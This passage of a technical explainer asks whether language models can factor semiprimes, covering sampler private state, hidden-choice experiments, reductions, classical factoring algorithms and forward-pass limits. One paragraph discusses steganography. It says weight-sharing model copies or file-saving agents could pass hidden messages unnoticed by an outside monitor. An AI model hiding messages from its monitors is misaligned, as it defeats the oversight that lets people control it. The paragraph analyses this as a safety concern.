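From step 2 on, it adds one to the count of every possible state. Otherwise, a state that never came up in the simulations would get probability zero, and the error, measured by KL divergence, could be infinite. By the formula in the proof, keeping the error to at most one bit for a line of twelve digits takes about 94 million simulated runs at each stage. For two 300-digit primes, the private state has almost 2,000 bits, and the method would need far too many runs to be practical.

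The theorem extends the impossibility result for the primes. If a sampler with k private bits could write product-first lines, its stateless imitation could factor in about 2^k times polynomial time. So if factoring takes more than polynomial time, k must grow faster than the logarithm of the length. A model needs so many private bits that trying all their values would take roughly as long as factoring.

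The factor 2^k is necessary for this way of imitating the sampler. Suppose the possible states come in pairs, and a separate hidden coin flip has decided which state of each pair can occur. Each simulated run reveals the result for one pair and nothing about the others. Arnon and colleagues show that estimating the probabilities with an average error of at most a quarter of a bit requires at least three eighths as many runs as there are states.

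They point out that this doesn't rule out an imitation that works differently. For example, when the private state is the primes, the number field sieve can recover it once their product is in the text, with far less work than trying 2^2,000 possibilities.

Arnon and colleagues also see a use for the theorem in AI safety. They prove that samplers with only logarithmically many private bits cannot pass hidden messages in ordinary-looking text if the sender and receiver share a public key but no secret. This is reassuring about a bare language model writing to a stranger. But two copies of the same model share their weights, which an outside monitor may not know, and an agent that can save files is not limited to so few private bits.

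### Putting the product in front afterwards

A model that can insert text at any position doesn't need private state. It writes 617 and 853, then inserts a 5 in front of them, a 2 after the 5, and so on until the line reads 526,301, 617, 853. Both primes are already in the text at each step, so the model only has to multiply, and it can work out which digit comes next from the length of the text. It produces the finished line with exactly the right probability.

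The Insertion Transformer, introduced in 2019, is an architecture of this kind. Arnon and colleagues study an abstract version that keeps only the current text between steps. They prove that it can produce the line "f(x), x" for every one-way function f, which no efficient sampler without private state can do from left to right.

Insertion can even help with pseudorandom generators, where no fixed order does. Arnon and colleagues construct one that an insertional sampler can handle:

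1. The sampler writes t² random bits in t groups of t. The seed has one bit per group, which is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.
2. It computes the output of an ordinary generator from this seed and writes it behind the groups.
3. Next to each of the original bits it inserts another random bit, to the left or to the right at random.

The last step hides the seed. If two neighbouring bits are equal, the reader knows the original bit, but if they are 0 and 1, the original could have been either. One such pair is enough to hide a group's seed bit, and almost every group has one. The sampler could read the seed while it was in use, but the finished text no longer shows it.

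If some one-way functions are very hard to invert, there are texts that an ordinary program can write efficiently but even an insertional sampler can't. In an example from Arnon and colleagues, every token contains one piece of x and one piece of f(x). Any half of the tokens determines f(x), while a fixed half gives no information about x. Whatever order the sampler chooses, halfway through it has settled on a value of f(x), and to finish the text it has to find a matching x. The tokens get longer as the text does, and it is an open question whether shorter ones would work.

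Most current language models write from left to right, so they can't go back and insert text within a single answer. They can get the same effect with a text editor or a hidden scratchpad.

### Do chatbots keep an unseen choice?

None of the experiments on unseen choices uses large primes, but several use numbers, objects or words. In the secret-number test from *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, the researchers asked about each number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate conversations. If the model had committed to a number, the shares of "yes" answers across the ten numbers would add up to 1.

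The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which means they denied almost every number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.09, but this seems to be a coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 with a choice of three numbers and 0.08 with a choice of twenty.

However, a sum of 1 wouldn't prove that a model remembers anything. When the researchers made the same version of GPT-4o answer almost deterministically, it said yes to seven about 90% of the time and almost never to any other number, for a sum of 0.99. A model that always says yes to seven and no to every other number passes the test without any memory, and the rule that turns 52 into 617 doesn't need memory either.

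The same researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini play a guessing game. The model supposedly thinks of an object and answers up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A game ends when no object on a list of 60 fits all the answers. On average, this happened after 41 questions for GPT-4o mini and 75 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o got through all 250 questions in 13.5% of its games.

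Most of the failures in the original game may be ordinary mistakes, although the researchers attribute them to the lack of a stored object. In another version, they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, and it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of the games.

In a third test, based on a magic trick, the model has to think of four numbers, copy them, shuffle them, set one aside and remove the others until one is left. If the steps are followed correctly, the last number always equals the one set aside. Without written reasoning, no model got the two to match in more than 26% of 150 attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got them to match in every attempt, and o3-mini did so in 97%.

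Those models could make up four numbers at the last question and work through the whole trick in their reasoning, without remembering any numbers from the beginning. Choosing late works as well as choosing early because nothing the model has already written depends on the numbers. In the product-first task, the product depends on the primes, so a model that waits to choose them until it has written the product has to factor it.

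Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models as hosts of Hangman. A simple program guessed letters for four turns. The researchers then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was one particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the letters so far. A model passed a game if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

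| What the host could keep between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| The conversation and the best of four add-on memory systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| All of its earlier hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A private note, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The add-on systems didn't help because they mostly summarise what the participants have said, and the host never says the word. The private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the saved reasoning.

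Private memory thus works very well as a remedy, but a host without it could also have passed by following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the most common English word that fits the letters so far. The plain 2025 models hardly ever passed, so they didn't find such a rule on their own.

Private memory wasn't always enough, either. In a second task, the models played a patient with an undisclosed illness while the program asked about symptoms. When the models could see all their earlier reasoning, Qwen3 235B passed 82% of the games, but Qwen3 32B passed 16%.

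## If someone else supplies the number, which answers amount to factoring it?

The methods in the previous section work only when the model has some choice over which number it writes, so they don't apply to the given-number task. Any procedure that reliably returns the two prime factors of a given number is a factoring procedure, whether it divides, searches or uses an undiscovered pattern in the digits. A claim that a network does this "without factoring" can only mean that the network answers a different question about the number, or that its method works only for special numbers.

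Computer scientists use reductions to find out whether another question is easier than factoring. They suppose that a fast method for answering the question exists, and try to build a fast factoring method from it. If they succeed, the question is at least as hard as factoring. Anyone who knows the factors can easily answer all the questions below, so the only doubt is whether a fast method for answering them would also give a fast way to factor.

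### Answers that give the factors away

Euler's function φ(N) counts the whole numbers from 1 to N that share no factor with N other than 1. For 526,301 = 617 × 853, we strike out the 853 multiples of 617 and the 617 multiples of 853. This strikes out 526,301 twice, so we add 1 back and get φ(526,301) = 524,832. For any product N of two different primes p and q, φ(N) = N − (p + q) + 1.

Someone who knows only N and φ(N) can therefore recover the primes:

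p + q = 526,301 − 524,832 + 1 = 1,470

(q − p)² = 1,470² − 4 × 526,301 = 55,696 = 236²

The factors are (1,470 − 236)/2 = 617 and (1,470 + 236)/2 = 853, which are the roots of x² − 1,470x + 526,301 = 0. One correct value of φ(N) is therefore enough to find the factors with simple arithmetic.

The value of φ(N) has to be exact, though. Boneh (1999) points out in *Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem* that φ(N) differs from N by less than 3√N if the larger prime is less than twice the smaller. N itself therefore gives roughly the first half of the digits of φ(N), so getting only those digits right is no evidence that a model has factored N.

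For numbers with more than two prime factors, the quadratic equation isn't enough. *A deterministic version of Pollard's p-1 algorithm* (2007) cites Michael Rabin's result that a method using random choices can factor such numbers completely from φ(N) in polynomial time on average. In 2007, it was still unknown whether a method without random choices could always do the same without relying on an unproved hypothesis. The reverse problem is to find all the numbers that have a given value of φ. According to *Complexity of Inverting the Euler Function*, a fast method for this would also lead to a fast way to factor semiprimes.

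The private key in RSA also reveals the factors. The owner of a key publishes N and an exponent e. To encrypt a message M, which is a number, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder on division by N. The owner decrypts with a private exponent d, chosen so that e × d − 1 is a multiple of φ(N). For N = 526,301 and e = 5, d is 209,933, and 5 × 209,933 − 1 = 1,049,664. Since φ(N) is only slightly smaller than N, the multiple must be twice φ(N), which gives 524,832 again. When e is large, the multiple is harder to guess, but Boneh describes a randomised method that uses square roots and has at least a one-in-two chance of working on each try.

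A square root of a number modulo N is a number whose square leaves that number as its remainder on division by N. Modulo a product of two odd primes, a number that has any square roots normally has four, because each of its two roots modulo one prime can go with either of its two roots modulo the other. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, based a signature scheme on the fact that anyone who can find these roots can factor N:

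1. Pick a random number, say 1,000, and square it. The remainder modulo 526,301 is 473,699.
2. Ask for a square root of 473,699 without revealing the 1,000.
3. The four roots are 1,000, 525,301, 314,904 and 211,397. If the answer is 1,000 or 525,301 (which is 526,301 − 1,000), start again with another number.
4. If the answer is 314,904, subtract 1,000 and find the greatest common divisor of 313,904 and 526,301. Euclid's algorithm quickly gives 853.

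Step 4 works because 314,904² and 1,000² leave the same remainder when divided by N, so N divides their difference, which is 313,904 × 315,904. Neither factor is a multiple of N, so each is divisible by one of the primes. Whoever answers can't tell which of the four roots we started from, so each try succeeds with probability one half. Twenty tries all fail about once in a million.

The tester has to choose the square, because a model that chooses its own can start from 1,000, write 473,699 and then give 1,000 as the root without factoring.

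The number 1 also has four square roots modulo 526,301. Two are obvious, 1 and 526,300, but the nontrivial ones, 156,100 and 370,201, reveal the factors in the same way. LibreTexts' *The Hardness of Factoring N* proves that a fast method for finding a nontrivial square root of 1, computing φ(N), computing d or factoring N gives a fast method for the other three.

### Answers that do not need the factors

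A test can determine whether N is prime without finding any of its factors. For example, if N = 526,301 were prime, dividing 2^526,300 by N would leave a remainder of 1. We can compute the remainder with about twenty squarings, reducing the result modulo N after each one. The remainder is 456,548, so N is not prime, but this doesn't directly reveal its factors. A few composite numbers pass this simple test, but better tests detect them.

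The Jacobi symbol seems to depend even more on the factors, because its usual definition uses them. To get the symbol of 5 for 526,301, we write +1 if 5 is a square modulo 617 and −1 if it isn't, do the same for 853, and multiply. Both values are −1, so the symbol is +1.

But the law of quadratic reciprocity lets us compute the symbol without the factors, using a chain of remainders much like Euclid's algorithm. Since 526,301 is one more than a multiple of 4, we can swap the two numbers and reduce 526,301 modulo 5. The remainder is 1, which is a square, so the symbol is +1. The same calculation works on basic RSA, where, as Boneh notes, anyone can compute the Jacobi symbol of a message from its encrypted form.

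The last digits of N also limit which endings its factors can have together. Because 526,301 ends in 01, a prime factor ending in 17 must have a partner ending in 53 (17 × 53 = 901), but we can't tell from the last digits whether either factor ends in 17. The first digits of N narrow the factors down as well. If both primes have three digits, the smaller one must lie between 527 and 725, so it starts with 5, 6 or 7. A model can learn such patterns and get many single digits right, so a tester who gives credit digit by digit could mistake this for partial factoring.

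### Answers whose difficulty is unknown

A Jacobi symbol of +1 doesn't settle whether a number is a square modulo N. For N = 526,301, both 5 and 19 have symbol +1, but only 19 is a square, since 108,036² leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by N. Anyone who knows the factors of N can identify the square by checking each prime separately. *Number-Theoretic Reference Problems* defines the general task, the quadratic residuosity problem, as deciding whether a number with symbol +1 is a square.

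For a semiprime, half of these numbers are squares, so guessing is right half the time. Nobody knows a fast method that does noticeably better without the factors, and nobody has shown that such a method would reveal them.

The situation is similar for the RSA problem of decrypting a message without the private key. For example, with N = 526,301 and exponent e = 5, the task might be to find the number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 263,309 when divided by N. The answer is 1,000. Factoring N solves this problem, but whether solving it always lets you factor N is a long-standing open question, with some evidence on both sides.

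Aggarwal and Maurer prove in *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring* that any fast algorithm from a restricted class that solves the RSA problem yields a fast factoring algorithm. Algorithms in this class may add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo N and check whether two results are equal, but they may not look at the digits of the numbers they work with. A language model reads digits, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The restriction is serious because it also excludes the fast method for computing the Jacobi symbol, which uses the numbers as written.

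However, Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan showed that one simple kind of reduction from factoring to the RSA problem with a small e can't exist if factoring is hard. The reductions they rule out follow a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps and call the RSA solver only a few times, so a more complicated reduction might still work.

A model that solved the RSA problem for other people's numbers could therefore break RSA encryption, but a tester couldn't conclude from its answers that it had factored those numbers.

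### Numbers with a shortcut

The other way to avoid solving the general factoring problem is to handle only numbers with some weakness. The simplest weakness is a small prime factor, which trial division finds quickly however long the number is. Products of two equally long primes don't have this weakness, but they can have others.

In 1643 Pierre de Fermat found a method for factoring a number N whose two factors are close together. We look for a whole number a such that a² − N is a square, b². Then N = a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). For 715,667, we start at 846 because the square root is just under that. Since 846² − 715,667 = 49 = 7², the factors are 846 − 7 = 839 and 846 + 7 = 853. If the first a fails, we add 1 and try again. For 526,301, we start at 726 and succeed on the tenth try, because 735² − 526,301 = 118².

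The number a that works is the average of the two primes, so the number of tries is roughly the distance from √N to that average, or about (q − p)²/(8√N). A gap ten times as large takes a hundred times as many tries. *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer* (Blake, 2023) gives an example with primes just above 2^100, where the method needs one step for a gap of about 2^40 and 131,072 steps for a gap of about 2^60. The method factors the product of two 300-digit primes almost at once if they share roughly their first 150 digits, but it would typically need more than 10^290 tries for two random primes of that length.

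In 1895 F. W. Lawrence extended Fermat's method to primes whose ratio is close to a known fraction. The ratio of 853 to 617 is about 1.38, which is near 7/5, so we multiply 526,301 by 7 × 5 and get 18,420,535. Fermat's method now succeeds on the first try, because 4,292² − 18,420,535 = 27². The factors are 4,265 = 5 × 853 and 4,319 = 7 × 617. A close enough estimate of the primes' ratio is therefore also enough to factor the number, though for long primes the estimate has to be correct to many digits.

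Another weakness appears when p − 1 has only small prime factors. For 617, p − 1 is 616 = 8 × 7 × 11. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^616 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 617, and so does 2 raised to any multiple of 616. One such multiple is 27,720, the smallest number divisible by everything from 1 to 12. Without knowing 617, we can compute the greatest common divisor of 2^27,720 − 1 and 526,301, which is 617. Boneh mentions that some RSA software rejects primes of this kind.

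Two numbers that share a prime are also easy to factor. The difference between 528,007 and 526,301 is 1,706, which is 2 × 853, and Euclid's algorithm finds the shared 853 in two steps. If a prompt contains several semiprimes, a model could use this method to factor any two that share a prime.

Finally, the number may have been in the model's training data. In 2020, a team led by Paul Zimmermann factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, and the factors are public. A model that outputs them correctly has probably memorized them.

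### How to test for real factoring

A tester can rule out most of these shortcuts by drawing two random primes, p and q, independently and of the same length for each question. The primes must be long enough that the model can't have memorised their products. There are about 400 million ten-digit primes, which give about 8 × 10^16 products of two primes, far more than any training text contains. The tester should also check that p − 1 and q − 1 each have a large prime factor and that no prime appears in two questions. An answer should count only if it gives both primes in full and they multiply to N.

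With short numbers, choosing the primes at random doesn't rule out Fermat's method, because it can factor any product of two three-digit primes within a few hundred tries. The tester can instead control the gap between the primes and see how the success rate changes. For primes near five billion, Fermat's method needs one try if the gap is 100,000, about 2,500 if it is 10 million, and about 25 million if it is one billion. If a model does well with the small gap and fails with the larger ones, it is probably using something like Fermat's method. A general factoring method would do about equally well with all three. The tester can check for Lawrence's version in the same way, using primes whose ratio is close to 7/5 or another simple fraction.

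How the tester generates the numbers can also leak information. Blake trained a small network to decide, from the binary digits of a 426-bit semiprime, whether the larger prime was between two and three times the smaller. This was true of half the examples, yet the network was right 72% of the time on numbers it hadn't seen. Blake had expected it to do no better than chance, asked others to replicate the result, and said biased training data was one possible cause.

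The published code does contain such a bias. It picks the size of the smaller prime according to the ratio and then discards every product that doesn't have exactly 426 bits. Products with a ratio between two and three therefore always land in the lower half of the 426-bit range, while about a third of the others land in the upper half. On such data, a rule that answers "yes" whenever N is below about 1.32 × 2^425 should be right about 72% of the time, which is what the network achieved. A tester who asks for partial information about the factors should also score a simple rule that uses only the first few digits of N, and credit the network only for what it achieves beyond that.

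## Is it serial depth or total work that stops one forward pass from factoring?

Factoring a long number takes a huge number of operations, but that alone doesn't show that a forward pass, which takes few steps in sequence, is too shallow to do it. Operations add depth only if they have to wait for one another, and the 128 trial divisions that factor 526,301 don't. Each of 128 machines could try one prime at the same time, and seven rounds of comparing their results in pairs would pick out the prime that worked.

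### Trial division in two blocks

A working transformer of this kind exists for small numbers. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write the weights of small networks directly in code, with no training. One task was to read a number below 100,000 and write its smallest prime factor, or the number itself if it is prime. The best network, by Claude Opus 5.5, has two blocks, each consisting of an attention step and a small network that works on one position at a time. Given 03127, which is 53 × 59, it does the following:

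1. Attention assembles the number. The attention weights on the five digits stand in the ratio 10,000 : 1,000 : 100 : 10 : 1. They have to add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the digits is 3,127/11,111. Multiplying by 11,111 gives 3,127 as a single value.
2. A row of 65 neurons, one for each prime up to 316, tests for divisibility. The neuron for the prime p computes 1 + 10,000 × (cos(2πn/p) − 1) and outputs 0 if this is negative. If p divides n, the cosine is 1 and so is the output. Otherwise n/p is at least 1/313 away from a whole number, which is enough to make the result negative. For 3,127, the neurons for 53 and 59 output 1.
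3. The smallest prime wins. The network doubles each neuron's output and subtracts the running total of all outputs up to and including that neuron. This leaves 2 − 1 = 1 for 53 and 2 − 2 = 0 for 59. Every other neuron ends up at zero or below, which counts as zero.
4. The second block writes the digits of the winning prime. If no neuron has fired, n is prime, and the block copies the input instead.

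Primes up to 316 are enough because a composite number below 100,000 has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The network writes its answer one digit at a time and repeats the whole calculation for each digit, so it needs no private state.

The network was right on all 200 examples the agent could see while working and on all 2,000 new ones. Two fresh sessions rebuilt it from a 181-word description, and both copies also scored 100%. According to that description, the network should be exact for every number from 2 to 99,999. The test covered only about 2% of these numbers, but the argument about square roots applies to all of them, so only a rounding error could make the network wrong.

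The network shows what two blocks can compute, but gives little evidence of what they would learn in training. It also uses a cosine where ordinary transformers use simpler functions, and it calculates with 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than those in most large models.

The same project produced a much deeper network for a task that looks easier, finding the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Each subtraction needs the result of the previous one, so the network runs a block of three neurons 1,000 times. A later version uses a better method and needs only 12 rounds of four steps, so most of the earlier depth came from the method.

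### More digits need more neurons

The same design could factor longer numbers with more neurons. Ten-digit numbers need one neuron for each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000. Twenty-digit numbers need about 455 million, one for each prime below 10 billion. A 64-bit number holds only about sixteen digits, so the network would also have to split each twenty-digit number into pieces, which takes extra layers.

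To factor the product of two 300-digit primes by trial division, the network would need more than 10^297 neurons. No network could be that wide, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The depth needed is much more modest. The divisions all run at once and, with a method designed for parallel hardware, would take perhaps one or two thousand steps. Comparing the results in pairs would then take 988 rounds. The total is far below 11,662, the upper bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the depth of the largest Gemma 3 model they analysed, so an existing model might well be deep enough for trial division on a 600-digit number.

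### Doing less work in more steps

Some algorithms do less work than trial division but need more depth. John Pollard's rho method, from 1975, starts with a small number and repeatedly squares it, adds 1, and takes the remainder modulo N. If we start with 2 and N is 526,301, the 12th and 26th results are different numbers, but both leave a remainder of 370 when divided by 853. Their difference is therefore a multiple of 853, and Euclid's algorithm finds the factor it shares with N. Since 853 isn't known in advance, a program computes the greatest common divisor of N and such differences as it goes, until one is larger than 1.

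If p is a prime factor of N, there are only p possible remainders modulo p, so a sequence that behaves like a random one repeats a remainder after roughly √p steps. For a twenty-digit semiprime, this means about 100,000 steps, compared with up to 455 million trial divisions. *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization* (Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Bārzdiņš, 2023) gives a time of about 0.03 seconds for a 17-digit (56-bit) number.

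But each step of the rho method needs the result of the one before. Running a hundred sequences in parallel finds a factor only about ten times as fast as running one. A chain of 100,000 steps is too long for a pass with a depth of 11,662. To factor a twenty-digit number, a transformer would therefore need either more depth than one pass has or hundreds of millions of neurons.

### How a sieve splits up the work

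For semiprimes of more than about 100 digits, the fastest known method is the general number field sieve. Its simpler predecessor, the quadratic sieve, is enough to show how the work divides. Both methods factor a semiprime N by finding two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, as Rabin's argument did in the previous section.

For N = 526,301 again, the square of 724 is 2,125 less than N, and 2,125 = 5³ × 17. The square of 704 is 30,685 less than N, and 30,685 = 5 × 17 × 19². Neither difference is a square, but their product is 8,075². So (724 × 704)² and 8,075² leave the same remainder modulo N. Subtracting 8,075 from 724 × 704 gives 501,621, and its greatest common divisor with N is 617.

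For a long number, the program fixes a list of small primes and collects a great many relations, which are values like 2,125 that factor completely into primes from the list. It then solves a system of equations in zeros and ones to find a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times in total, as Lawrence outlines in *quadratic sieve*.

The search for relations can be divided almost perfectly among processors, because no relation depends on another. *Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus* reports that in 1999, about 300 computers at twelve sites in six countries shared this search for a 155-digit challenge number, using 35.7 years of processor time in 3.7 months. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a quadratic sieve for graphics processors, has since factored the same number in about 700 processor-hours. It spread the search over 64 processors and ran the remaining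 steps on one.

Eric Lu's factorisation of a 260-digit number, described in the first section, divides in much the same way. According to Root.cz, the search for relations took 3,813 days of graphics-processor time. Choosing the polynomials that generate the candidates, which also splits well across processors, took another 643. The main computation lasted about two weeks, so about 350 processors must have been running on average.

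The remaining 467 days went into solving the equations, which formed a matrix with about 656 million rows. Programs usually solve such a system by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Many processors can share each multiplication, but the next multiplication can't start without its result. If the program handles 64 vectors at once, a matrix of this size takes about ten million multiplications in a row.

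Even this chain is avoidable. Methods known since the 1980s can solve a system of n equations in a number of rounds proportional to (log n)². For 656 million equations, (log₂ n)² is only about 860. Nobody uses these methods on such matrices because they need far more operations in total than the long chain does.

### The record and one forward pass

Lu's record lasted sixteen days, until Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit challenge number RSA-896 on 19 September 2026. (Some of these numbers are named for their length in bits and others for their length in digits, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*.) Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Weis had help from Claude and used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, but doesn't give the total computing time.

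The formula for the sieve allows a rough estimate. In the notation of the first section, its cost is L[1/3, c] with c = (64/9)^(1/3), or about 1.92:

cost ≈ exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula leaves out a correction that matters at practical sizes, so it is better for comparing two numbers than for predicting a running time from scratch. It implies that factoring RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring Lu's number. With a program as fast as Lu's, that would take nearly 13,000 processor-days, or about six days on all 2,048 chips.

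The older RSA-250 computation is easier to convert into operations because the type of processor is known. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, gives the total as roughly 2,700 years on one processor core running at 2.1 billion cycles a second. That is about 1.8 × 10^20 clock cycles. The formula scales this up to about 540,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit (309-digit) number. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) estimates 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years, so the formula seems to work well enough over this range.

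The table compares the three methods for products of two equally long primes. The figures are primes to try for trial division, steps for the rho method, and clock cycles for the sieve. The clock cycles were measured for 250 digits and extrapolated for 600.

| Method | 20-digit product | 250-digit product | 600-digit product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^122 | 10^297 |
| Pollard's rho | 10^5 | 3 × 10^62 | 10^150 |
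| Number field sieve | not worthwhile | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^31 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights. It uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 54 billion operations. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the work at the last digit of N and after it can depend on all of N.

By this count, factoring RSA-250 takes more than three billion times as many operations as Gemma 3 can perform between reading the complete number and writing the next digit. The real gap is probably larger, since a processor core can do several operations in one clock cycle. A model with a thousand times as many weights would still fall short by a factor of about three million. For the product of two 300-digit primes, Gemma 3 falls short by a factor of about 3 × 10^20.

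These comparisons assume the best known algorithm and count all operations as equal. They don't depend on the layers' depth, so even with unlimited depth, a pass with this many operations couldn't run the sieve on numbers this long.

Total work may not rule out factoring shorter numbers in one forward pass. Hermann Stamm-Wilbrandt, who maintains a version of the factoring program msieve, lists running times on a desktop processor that does roughly five billion cycles a second. A 59-digit semiprime took about one second, a 79-digit one 70 seconds, and a 100-digit one an hour and a half. The 59-digit number therefore took about five billion cycles, fewer than the 54 billion operations Gemma 3 does for one token, while the 79-digit number took about 350 billion. If a network could use every operation as efficiently as msieve does, total work would limit it to numbers of around 60 or 70 digits.

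A transformer can't use its operations that freely. It multiplies vectors by fixed weights in a fixed order, while a sieve program can access memory in any order and base its next step on what it has just found. For twenty-digit numbers, trial division would leave Gemma 3 about 120 operations for each of the 455 million primes, if it used its weights for nothing else. So for numbers with about 20 to 70 digits, total work alone doesn't explain why a model fails. The depth of the pass, the layout of the network and the difficulty of learning the right weights may all contribute.

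### A task that does seem to need depth

Repeated squaring modulo N behaves in the opposite way. It starts with 2 and repeats one step t times: square the current number and take the remainder after dividing by N. The result is 2^(2^t) modulo N. Each squaring takes little computation, and the total work is only t squarings. But each squaring needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a way to finish much sooner without the factors of N, even with many processors.

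In 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this to design time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has spent a certain amount of time computing. Three years later Rivest published one that needed about 80 trillion squarings modulo a 616-digit number, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running one ordinary processor for about three and a half years, and a thousand more processors wouldn't have helped him much.

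The person who sets the puzzle needs to know the answer without waiting, and the factors make this possible. Euler proved that the powers of 2 modulo an odd number N repeat every φ(N) steps, so we can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder modulo φ(N), which is easy to compute from the primes. For N = 526,301, where φ(N) is 524,832, and t = 1,000:

1. The remainder of 2^1,000 modulo 524,832 is 148,864. Computing it takes nine squarings and a few doublings.
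2. The answer is therefore 2^148,864 modulo 526,301, which is 385,749. This takes another 17 squarings and a few doublings.

So anyone who knows 617 and 853 needs 26 squarings instead of 1,000. For Rivest's puzzle, the same shortcut reduces 80 trillion squarings to about 2,100.

Fabrot's processor did a modest amount of work in a very long chain of steps. Factoring Rivest's 616-digit number would have taken vastly more work, but most of it could have run in parallel. A transformer fails at the two tasks for different reasons. A forward pass with 11,662 sequential steps can't do a million squarings one after another, even though it performs more than enough total operations for many shorter puzzles. In factoring a long semiprime, the pass runs out of operations before it runs out of steps.

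Repeated squaring and factoring are connected, though, because if factoring were easy enough, anyone could factor N, take the shortcut and skip the long chain. The belief that repeated squaring is serial therefore depends on the belief that factoring takes too much work. A machine with unlimited width could break a time-lock puzzle by trying every prime at once.

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut that works without the factors.

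### What remains unproved about factoring

Whether factoring needs depth is an interesting question only if the total number of operations can grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of N. Without that limit, a network could be wide enough to store the factors of every number of a given length in a table and look up the right entry in a few steps.

With that restriction, the answer is unknown. No one has proved that factoring is outside TC0, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve. But no known algorithm comes close to showing that it is in TC0, because every known classical method needs more than polynomial work at any depth.

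Nobody has proved that factoring requires this much work, either. Such a proof would also settle the best-known open problem in computer science, by showing that P (the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time) differs from NP (the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time). So the claim that total work prevents a model from factoring long semiprimes rests on the best algorithms found so far.

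This is also why the rumours about a polynomial-time factoring algorithm matter here. By the end of November 2026, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing them. Freedom Bunker reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who says he has a copy of a result that Anthropic is about to publish, wrote that it is significant but doesn't concern RSA. If somebody published a polynomial-time algorithm with a small enough exponent, a large network might be able to do the total work. Whether it could factor long numbers in a single forward pass would then depend on how many of the algorithm's steps had to run in sequence.

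## How large a number have neural networks learned to factor?

Neural networks can learn to factor numbers of about ten digits, but those that do so reliably need thousands of passes per number. The largest number a network has factored has 21 digits, and that success may have been luck. In all the experiments below, the network receives the number rather than choosing it, so they are versions of the given-number task.

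The experiments measure a number's length in bits, or binary digits. The number 526,301 has 20 bits, and every ten additional bits add about three decimal digits.

### Predicting the factors directly

In 2005 Jansen and Nakayama trained a network to predict the factors of 20-bit numbers from their binary digits. According to Freivalds and colleagues, it was right 37% of the time. The rate rose to 90% when a program also tried correcting up to four bits of the answer. A ten-bit factor alone allows 385 such corrections, but there are only 172 primes below 1,024. Trying those primes would have been less work and would never have failed. (The hand-built transformer in the previous section works that way.)

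### Repairing a random guess

Freivalds and colleagues found in 2023 that their network couldn't learn to produce the factors from scratch, so they trained it to repair a partly wrong answer, an approach called discrete denoising diffusion. For each training example, a program multiplied two random odd numbers and added noise to their bits. The network received the product and the noisy bits and had to restore the original numbers. It had 5.8 million parameters and trained for two weeks on two graphics processors, using ten million examples of 16 to 56 bits.

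To factor a number N, the method works as follows:

1. It treats every bit of both factors as equally likely to be 0 or 1, and draws a random sample.
2. The network reads N and the sample, and predicts the correct bits.
3. A program multiplies the two predicted factors and stops if the product is N.
4. Otherwise it moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards a mixture of the prediction and noise, draws a new sample and goes back to step 2. The share of noise shrinks with every round.

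The network factored 98% of 32-bit numbers within 8,192 passes and 31% of 40-bit numbers within 16,384. None of the test primes had appeared as a factor in training, so it wasn't recognising memorised primes.

But much of the network's success comes from the check in step 3, which gives it thousands of attempts at each number. There are 6,542 primes below 2^16, so trial division would factor every 32-bit number in fewer attempts than the network had. For 40-bit numbers, a program that tried 16,384 primes picked at random from the 82,025 below 2^20 would find one of the two factors about 36% of the time, which is slightly better than the network. With random odd numbers instead of primes, it would succeed only about 6% of the time, so the network had learned something useful, though less useful than a list of primes.

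These results don't show that a network can factor in one pass. Each pass starts from the result of the previous one, so 16,384 passes allow 16,384 times as many sequential steps as a single pass. Given only random bits and N, as in the first pass, the network could predict only the highest and lowest bits of each factor. The lowest bit is always 1 because the factors are odd, and the size of N largely determines the highest. Part of the failure on the other bits is unrelated to factoring, because the training data didn't fix which factor comes first and the network had no way to determine which order to predict.

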